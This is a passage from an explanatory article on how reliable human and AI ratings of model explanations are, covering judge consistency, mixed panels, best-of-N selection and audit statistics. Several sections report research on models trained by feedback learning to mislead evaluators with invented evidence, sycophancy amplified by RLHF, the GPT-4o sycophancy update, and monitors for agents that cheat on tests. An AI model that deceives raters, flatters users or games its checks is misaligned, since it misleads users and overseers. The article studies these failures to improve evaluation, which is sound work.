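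Asking an AI rater again is a poor way to fix these problems, because repetition improves consistency much more than accuracy, and one or two calls already gave a self-consistency of at least 0.80. Other studies disagree about how consistent AI raters are. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that they often contradicted themselves, though newer and larger models did so less. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares 86% consistency for AI raters with 81% agreement between people. This unfairly favors the AI raters, since one rater's agreement with itself is being compared with agreement between different people. The study also found that averaging does not remove a preference for whichever answer comes first.

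Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce illusory halo. When six of the cheaper models did this, the median correlation between their leftover errors on different criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was exploratory, and, as with human raters, noisier scores could explain part of the drop. There was no convincing sign that the halo was stronger in the original scores than in trained people's scores.

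### Plausible explanations also sway AI raters

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI raters on answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The raters saw the picture but no answer key. The researchers kept each answer the same and changed only what came with it. These are the average rejection rates for 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones:

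| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning trace | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The AI raters became more lenient toward both right and wrong answers, but their ability to tell them apart did not clearly change on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the leniency. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification.

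The content of the explanation seems to matter. Generic text that looked like an explanation made the raters slightly stricter, and an explanation of a different answer made them much stricter. Persuasive arguments misled the raters even on easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves. On those questions, the arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

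Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling raters to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before judging, helped on average, but the results varied. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1 point. Designers therefore have to test the model they choose with the instructions they plan to give it.

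### When a mixed panel helps

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) combined human and AI scores in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty college students learning Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two texts of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI raters.

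A panel of one person and two AI raters was more reliable than a panel of three AI raters. For emails, however, it was less reliable than one person and one AI rater. The average gave every rater equal weight, so adding the second AI rater cut the person's share from a half to a third. The models are now old and the sample was small, but the weighting problem applies to any panel.

Whether a second rater improves accuracy depends on how large their errors are and how far they coincide with the first rater's. An error here is the difference between a rater's score and the correct one, after removing the rater's average severity. If two raters have error variances σ²(1) and σ²(2), and their errors have a covariance of c, the error variance of their average is

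(σ²(1) + σ²(2) + 2c) / 4

The covariance is the correlation between their errors multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose every rater has an error variance of 0.60. With invented correlations, the possible panels compare like this:

| Panel | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | | 0.60 |
| The same AI rater twice | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Two people | 0.5 | 0.45 |
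| One person and one AI rater | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Calling the same AI rater a second time adds almost nothing because it repeats the same mistakes. The pair of one person and one AI rater does best here only because the two make different mistakes, not because the AI rater is more accurate.

A much weaker AI rater can make the panel worse than the person alone. If its error variance is 1.80 and the correlation is still 0.2, the simple average has an error variance of 0.70. The designer can instead give the AI rater a weight of

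(σ²(H) − c) / (σ²(H) + σ²(A) − 2c)

where H is the person and A the AI rater. This comes to about 0.20 and lowers the error variance to 0.52. If the correlation were 0.58 instead, the best weight would be zero.

Human and AI raters may miss the same flaws, because plausible explanations make both more willing to accept wrong answers. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the correlation between their errors is low. The coefficients that Song and colleagues report can't show whether the raters share these errors.

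The designer can use a check set to measure how often a person and an AI rater miss the same flawed explanations. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 4. If they miss the same 20, adding the AI rater doesn't catch any more flawed explanations. Rejecting every explanation that either rater rejects also increases false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound explanations and these errors are unrelated, together they will wrongly reject about 19%. Sending disagreements to an expert avoids many of those false alarms but costs more.

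Using several different AI models may reduce the overlap. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% correct. Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may be due to chance. The researchers had told the judges what to believe beforehand and had given the mixed panels varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

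A designer can also divide the work between people and AI. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. In a simple version, the AI rater decides the cases it is sure about and people decide the rest. This works only if the AI rater's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the image study, AI raters accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation. The designer should therefore check the AI rater's accuracy at each level of confidence, on answers with explanations, and still send people a random sample of the confident cases.

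People on a mixed panel should score each explanation before they see the AI rater's verdict, because otherwise they may repeat its mistakes. The same problem arises if one model both scores the explanations and writes the critiques that people read. If that model wrongly approves step 3 of the canoe rationale, its critique will leave out the error, and the person and the AI rater may then agree because of the model's mistake.

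## Using the ratings to train a model

A wrong score in an audit affects the verdict on one system, but training on ratings teaches the model to write more of whatever raises the score, including things raters like but shouldn't reward. Ratings can therefore be quite accurate for an ordinary set of explanations and still be a poor training target.

### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to optimize for a rating is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N explanations for one question and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. Full training favours high ratings in much the same way, but it also changes what the model writes, and its effects are harder to calculate.

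In the invented pilot, accuracy contributed a variance of 0.18 to the scores, a shared liking for fluency 0.12 and the residual 0.60. Suppose the same eight raters score all 16 candidates. Severity cancels, the residual shrinks to 0.075, and the average ratings have a variance of 0.375. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by each trait's correlation with the rating gives the traits' average gains, in their own standard deviations:

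accuracy: 1.766 × √(0.18 / 0.375) = 1.22

fluency: 1.766 × √(0.12 / 0.375) = 1.00

The chosen explanation is much more accurate than average, so choosing by rating helped somewhat. It is also a good deal more fluent, which has no value if the aim is accuracy. Its rating is 1.08 points above average, with 48% of that gap due to accuracy, 32% to fluency and 20% to lucky rating errors. A new panel would not repeat the lucky errors but would still reward fluency. It would rate the explanation about 0.87 points above average, with two fifths of that gap due to fluency.

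Adding raters increases both gains. With 100 raters instead of eight, accuracy rises by 1.35 standard deviations and fluency by 1.11.

These figures are based on the assumptions that accuracy, fluency and rating errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the 16 candidates vary as much as the explanations in the pilot did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses a similar case, in which a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, true quality always rises with the score, but by less. In the paper's experiments, however, quality stopped rising and eventually fell, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

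### When polish and accuracy conflict

If more fluent candidates tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, the gains in the example shrink to 0.93 for accuracy and 0.50 for fluency. Accuracy still improves because it affects the ratings more than fluency does.

If raters care more about fluency, selecting the highest-rated explanations can make them less accurate. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and fluency 0.6, with a correlation of −0.7, the highest-rated of 16 explanations is rated 0.92 points above average, but its accuracy is 0.41 standard deviations below average. In general, selection lowers accuracy if the correlation is more negative than −(accuracy's standard deviation / fluency's standard deviation). The two-by-two test gives a designer some idea of how strongly fluency affects the ratings.

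The conflict may also involve only a few candidates. If 2% of a model's explanations contained a false argument so persuasive that raters always scored it highest, best-of-16 selection would choose one of them 28% of the time, and best-of-64 selection 73% of the time. A pilot with 100 unselected explanations would include about two of them, which would barely affect the overall correlation between ratings and accuracy.

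Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for this. Let g be 1 for explanations with a certain fault and 0 for the rest, and let U be the share of the model's explanations that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-N selection changes the frequency of the fault by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for the very highest scores, so only the fault's frequency among the top-rated explanations matters much. A pilot samples few of these explanations.

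They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They used factual questions that included a mistaken belief, much like the canoe question with "I think it goes up" added. A model wrote 64 answers that agreed with each belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

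### Reliability does not predict the gain

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to forecast how much a scoring method would improve texts before anyone trained on it. They used existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Instead of training a model, they gave high-scoring texts slightly more weight and measured how much the weighted average of human ratings rose. They approximated the gain as

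A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far the weights have moved from equal. A depends on how closely the score follows human ratings, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off.

They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and tested the forecast on the rest. When one rater scored the summaries and the scores were checked against the other raters', the average gain was 0.215 and the average forecast error was 0.017. A forecast that used the reliability of the ratings, but not how closely the score followed them, was off by 0.088. When GPT-4o supplied the scores, this reliability-based forecast was off by 0.151, more than twice the error from predicting no gain.

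The method works only for weak selection. Choi and colleagues checked values of d up to 0.10, but picking the better of two candidates usually gives a higher value, and best-of-16 selection gives about 1.84. They also measured quality by other people's ratings, which contain any bias the raters share. To forecast gains in accuracy, a designer would have to estimate A and B from explanations whose accuracy experts have checked.

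### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judged a model's output before and after the model was trained on this kind of reward. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question. In a programming task, the model wrote Python programs. The ten students who judged them could run their own tests and had ten minutes per program.

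For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests that the students wrote. The last two columns cover problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

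| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approval rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and by 18.3 in the last, but the models barely improved at the tasks. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise. After training, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people much less.

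Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that for 86% to 88% of the questions, the model being trained lacked the information it needed to answer.

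Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and repeated the training with Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Nor did they retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

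The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, because a competent developer would supply the whole passage. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. But the experiment shows what can happen when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is right. Undergraduates who rate the canoe rationale create a similar situation, because their ratings reward whatever sounds right.

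Another experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), had similar results. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Raters who missed a swapped choice

Training also assumes that a recorded choice reflects a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of those ten cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected instead.

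People missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). In 42 of those cases, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. One person had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then described the substitute, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In another 69 cases the reasons fitted the original choice, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either answer.

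These results cast doubt on written reasons as a check on a choice, because people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made. Repeating the comparison on another day would be a better check. The results don't show that the original choices were wrong, though. People could see both answers when they chose, and someone can choose well and still overlook a substitution when only one answer is on the screen.

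Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI raters by telling them they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but some relied on their earlier reasoning, which was still in the conversation. DeepSeek R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time with that reasoning in the conversation and 51.7% without it. Openly urging the raters to reconsider worked better than the false claim, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% among the 13 models with usable data.

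### How much damage wrong labels do

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset and randomly reversed the recorded preference in 10% to 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the result, a small one called DeBERTa and a larger one based on Gemma.

The reward margin is the average gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, barely fell at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels and by 4.5 points with 30%.

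An example shows how this difference can arise. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits their choices puts A ahead by ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. Reversing 30% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, and its lead to ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66. The lead shrinks by 70%, but A still has the higher score, so accuracy is unchanged. Best-of-N selection would still choose A too, because it uses only the order of the scores.

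With 30% of the labels reversed, however, DeBERTa ordered 20% of the test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version. It also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random label errors can therefore strengthen a length bias, even if they are unrelated to length.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu warns that people's choices are probably also least stable on close calls. But this test is harsher than careless rating would be, because Wu reversed every label in the small-margin group, while people who guess on a close call still pick the better answer about half the time.

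Wu's final test used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the reward model scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew. Wu judged the picks with another reward model, trained on the original labels, so the test measures how far the corrupted models depart from that one. It doesn't show whether people would have found the chosen answers worse, or whether the original labels were based on the right qualities.

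### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval has also misled a developer about a widely used model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

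OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not separate the effects of these changes, so the click-based reward may be only part of the cause.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which the training had just rewarded. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

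### Rules for collecting training ratings

The same person should compare both candidates. Otherwise, a reward model may learn to prefer the style of whichever model had the more lenient raters. Raters also probably shouldn't judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who do so reward agreement more because they may hold the mistaken belief that the question expresses.

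Working conditions could also push all the raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing material may change what people prefer. They offer no data, but a designer can easily record when each comparison took place and what the rater had been working on, then check whether preferences shift.

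Accuracy needs a separate check by someone who can find the errors. In the best-of-16 example, suppose raters judge accuracy from a plain list of claims, and this halves the effect of fluency on their scores, cutting its variance from 0.12 to 0.03. With eight raters, the gain in accuracy rises from 1.22 to 1.40 standard deviations and the gain in fluency falls from 1.00 to 0.57. Both results are better than those from hiring 100 raters and leaving the bias unchanged.

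The developer can then rank any explanation with a confirmed false step below those without one, however much raters like it, and use preferences only to choose between explanations that pass this check. Rewarding accuracy alone isn't enough if people have to use the explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on true correctness, its arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

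For a known bias, the developer can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common:

(1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here β is the strength of the training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, where r is the reward. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. The paper does not test this penalty in training. The penalty also depends on a detector of agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

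Close calls need more ratings than clear ones. Two people could compare every pair, with three more joining only when the first two disagree. If they disagree on 30% of 1,000 pairs, the total is 2,900 ratings instead of the 5,000 needed for five on every pair. The reward model should learn from all the votes, not just the majority's choice. If 55% of all raters would prefer A, the majority in a group of nine would still pick B 38% of the time, and recording that as a clear win for B would teach the model a strong preference when raters are almost evenly split. When one explanation in a close call seems more polished and the other more accurate, an expert should check the reasoning.

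Human checks should continue throughout training because the explanations keep changing. At regular intervals, the developer can mix new explanations with some from before training and give them to people whose ratings have never been used to train the reward model, without telling them which are which. Experts establish which explanations are flawed. The developer then tracks how many explanations are sound and how many of the flawed ones the raters approve.

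If each flawed explanation is judged once, these checks need about 93 flawed explanations from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 45% to 65%, and about 390 to detect a rise to 55%. If false approval does rise, the developer should return to an earlier version, have experts identify the errors that people missed, and add the resulting comparisons to the reward model's training data before continuing.

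## Using the ratings in an audit

When an auditor uses ratings to decide whether a system meets a fixed standard, a rater's severity can affect the result, although it cancels out in training comparisons. The auditor also has to choose explanations that are typical of real use and look for serious failures that are too rare to affect the average rating.

### Why an audit needs many raters

Suppose an auditor pays for three ratings of each of 100 explanations and wants the system's average score. With the components from the invented pilot (0.30 for explanations, 0.10 for severity and 0.60 for the residual), the error variance of that average is

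0.30 / 100 + 0.10 / n + 0.60 / 300

where n is the number of people who share the 300 ratings equally. If the same three people score everything, the total is 0.038 and the standard error is its square root, 0.20. If 30 people score ten explanations each, the severity term falls from 0.033 to 0.003 and the standard error to 0.09.

If the system averages 4.2 and the pass mark is 4, three raters give a 95% interval from 3.8 to 4.6, so the result is inconclusive. Thirty raters give an interval from 4.02 to 4.38, and the system passes. Having the three raters score more explanations would hardly narrow their interval, because even with 1,000 explanations their standard error would be 0.18, nearly all of it due to differences in how severely they rate.

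In training, the same person should judge both candidate explanations. An audit against a fixed standard has no second candidate, so the auditor has to average ratings from many people. A Rasch correction can't replace this averaging because it only compares the panel's members with one another. If the standard is "no worse than last year's model", the audit becomes a comparison, and the same person should again score both explanations of each question.

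### Confidence intervals that include the raters

An auditor who ignored rater severity would calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 explanations' average scores. With the same three raters throughout, that gives √(0.50 / 100) = 0.07, but the real standard error is 0.20. A 95% interval based on 0.07 would contain the right value only about 52% of the time. Rating 1,000 explanations would make the interval narrower but less reliable, because the calculated error would fall to 0.02 while the real one would fall only to 0.18. The interval would then contain the right value about 19% of the time.

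Solomon Messing documents this problem for AI raters in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In one test, three AI raters judged 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a set designed to check whether AI answers are safe. The choice of rater contributed 43.8% of the error variance in the overall score, and raters' disagreements about particular answers contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, intervals from a single AI rater and a single wording contained the target value only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons.

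Messing proposes running a small crossed pilot that also varies the wording of the instructions, then calculating the audit's standard error from all the resulting variance components. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times this standard error. In the simulation, these intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time. They are too wide if the auditor cares only about the verdict of one particular panel, but few auditors do. The pilot also shows which expenses are worthwhile. Using three AI raters and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error of the safety score by 49% and cost nine times as much. A much larger design cost 120 times as much and removed only another 5%.

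An auditor estimating severity from only three people's averages would have to replace 1.96 with 4.3, so a pilot with human raters needs many more than three. As Messing acknowledges, the method covers only reliability, so it can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share.

Because of measurement error, a developer can also get a higher score by repeating the audit. If a developer commissioned five audits of the same system, each with three new raters and a standard error of 0.20, and published only the highest score, it would be 0.23 points too high on average.

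### Sampling from real use

The formula includes 0.30 / 100 because the auditor could have picked 100 other explanations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates for the wider set have wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider set. An auditor nearly always wants to know about the wider set.

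No formula can correct for an unrepresentative sample, though. The system card for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI published in April 2026, includes a test of factual errors in conversations that users had reported for such errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are not representative. They are useful for comparing two models on hard material, but not for estimating how often either model is wrong in ordinary use. To estimate that, the auditor needs a random sample of the system's explanations.

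Auditors have good reason to include extra explanations from rare but important situations, such as the mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations in an example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They then have to correct for this oversampling when calculating the overall rate of misleading explanations. If half the sample comes from such conversations, and 20% of those explanations are misleading compared with 4% of the others, the rate in the sample is 12%, but the rate in real use is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%.

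### Looking for rare failures

If 99 explanations score 4.5 and one dangerously misleading explanation scores 1, the average is still 4.47. An audit therefore needs a separate limit on serious failures. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

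Finding no failures in an audit only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If raters read 300 explanations and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 1.4% if raters catch only 70% of failures. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 explanations, raters would need to read about 3,000 explanations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case if they catch every failure, and about 4,300 if they catch 70%.

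Few auditors can pay people to read that much. NIST used AI reviewers to search for models that cheated on its tests, because checking every transcript by hand was infeasible. When a failure is rare, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise setting up such searches to miss as few cases as possible, since people can easily check the few that are flagged. That check is essential because, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows, about half of the AI's flags are false if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the AI wrongly flags one acceptable item in 1,000.

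People should also read a random sample of the explanations the AI did not flag. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 200 of 10,000 explanations and experts confirm 40 of them as failures. The experts then read a random 500 of the unflagged explanations and find two more failures. This suggests the AI missed about 39 failures, roughly half of the total. Because the estimate comes from only two cases, the real number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

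### Correcting a failure rate for what raters miss

Many audits report the share of explanations that raters flagged. Suppose raters flag 16% of a system's explanations as misleading, and a check set shows that they catch 70% of misleading explanations and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If b is the true share of misleading explanations, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the share they flag is

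p = bH + (1 − b)F

Solving this for b gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

b = (p − F) / (H − F)

Here b is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10, so 10 of every 100 explanations are misleading. Raters flag 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 sound ones, for a total of 16.

If raters really catch only half of the misleading explanations, b is 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. An auditor who measured the hit rate on errors that were too easy to spot would report 10% for a system whose true rate is 15%.

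The hit and false alarm rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI raters and include this uncertainty. In its simplest form, the standard error of b is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + b² H(1 − H)/m₁ ] / (H − F)

where n is the number of explanations in the audit, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and misleading ones in the check set. These are the intervals for an audit of 1,000 explanations:

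| Check set | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Hit and false alarm rates known exactly | 6% to 14% |
| 100 sound, 100 misleading | 0% to 20% |
| 100 sound, 400 misleading | 0% to 20% |
| 400 sound, 100 misleading | 4% to 16% |

Most of the added uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because most of the explanations in the audit are sound. Adding sound explanations to the check set therefore helps much more in this case than adding misleading ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. They also show that the share of misleading explanations can differ between the check set and the audit, provided that raters catch misleading explanations and wrongly flag sound ones at the same rates in both.

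The formula treats every rating as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if a few people give all the ratings. An auditor can instead use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on randomly redrawn data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redrew its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new hit and false alarm rates from the range consistent with its check set. An audit should also redraw the raters.

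The correction becomes unreliable when raters can barely tell misleading explanations from sound ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when H is close to F. If raters catch 20% of misleading explanations and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, a one-point change in the flag rate changes the estimate by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns an AI rater that found about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer-service conversations. The paper calculates that if the rater flagged 10% of the material, 29% to 56% could be defective, but it offers this only as an illustration because nobody had measured the false alarm rate.

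Even after a careful correction, two estimates may still disagree. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference between two test conditions of 11.3 percentage points using an automatic scorer and 7.0 using the study's main AI rater. Correcting the scorer's results separately for each condition reduced its estimate to 3.2 points, which was almost as far from 7.0 as the original. An audit should therefore report the raw and corrected rates side by side.

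### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark needs a justification that doesn't depend on the ratings. One established approach in exams, the contrasting groups method, starts with experts who know how people will use the explanations. They sort a sample into acceptable and unacceptable without seeing any ratings. The auditor then looks at what different pass marks would have done, as in this invented example with equal numbers of each kind:

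| Pass mark | Unacceptable explanations that pass | Acceptable explanations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30% | 8% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 4% | 46% |

A pass mark of 4.0 results in the fewest total errors. If passing an unacceptable explanation does five times as much harm as failing an acceptable one, 4.5 is better. If no mark separates acceptable from unacceptable explanations reasonably well, the ratings are unsuitable for the audit and it should stop. To judge the whole system, the auditor also has to decide what share of explanations may fall below the mark.

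Some thresholds come from human performance instead. For a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. That is roughly the third-best expert's score, so recruiting one or two different experts could have changed it. The threshold also only allows a comparison with those experts and doesn't establish what score is good enough.

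The auditor must also decide who benefits from measurement error. If the auditor only compares the score with the pass mark, a system whose true average is exactly on the mark will pass half the time. Requiring the score to exceed the mark by 1.645 standard errors cuts this to 5%. In the earlier example, a system would then need 4.15 with 30 raters and 4.32 with three, which gives developers a reason to pay for the larger panel. An audit with only a pass and a fail is easier to defend than one with more bands, because extra bands create more boundaries where error can change the verdict, as Ofqual's figures for exam grades illustrate.

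### Anchor items and drift

A pass mark of 4 is harder to reach if next year's raters are harsher. To compare the two rounds, the auditor can include some explanations from the first round in the second, without identifying them to the raters. If 30 raters in each round score the same 20 of these anchor items, the average might be 3.9 in the first round and 3.7 in the second. Given the variance components from the pilot, the averages from two panels drawn from the same population would differ by more than 0.18 only about one time in 20, so the raters' standard has probably shifted. The auditor can correct for this by adding 0.2 to the second round's scores, so a new system that scored 4.0 would get 4.2.

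This adjustment is valid only if raters have become harsher toward old and new explanations alike. They may instead have grown used to more polished writing, so only the old explanations look worse. Adding 0.2 would then make the new system's rating too high. Having raters score a few plainly written explanations from the new system would help distinguish the two cases, as would repeating the test for fluency bias. The auditor should also check whether raters still catch the same share of errors.

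Drift can also happen within a round. If raters together score 60 anchors each week, the weekly average will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.10 points. A warning limit of two standard errors, or 0.2 points, would produce at least one false alarm in 43% of 12-week audits. A limit of three standard errors would do so in about 3%.

The systems and the tools also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating an AI reviewer whenever its underlying model changes. The International Network recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every version being compared. Human panels need anchors because they can't stay the same forever.

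### What recent audits report about raters

Published evaluations increasingly cover how models reach their results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, now analyses test transcripts as well as pass rates. People rarely read all the transcripts. They mostly label a small sample, which evaluators use to check an AI reviewer.

The GPT-5.5 card describes a monitor that scores coding agents' behaviour for severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI staff labeled 21 real transcripts as severity 3, and the monitor scored these 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline, it did so 69% of the time. People mainly review transcripts that the monitor scores 3 or 4, so those it scores lower are less likely to be reviewed. With only 21 clear cases, the monitor's true hit rate could be as low as 84% even if it had caught all of them every time. The account of this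 test doesn't report how many people labeled each transcript or how often they agreed.

The GPT-5 card gives a single agreement figure, 75%, between an AI grader and people who independently checked the same factual claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may well be true, but if most of the claims were correct, chance alone could produce 75% agreement. Inspecting only the disagreements also leaves out errors that both the grader and the people missed.

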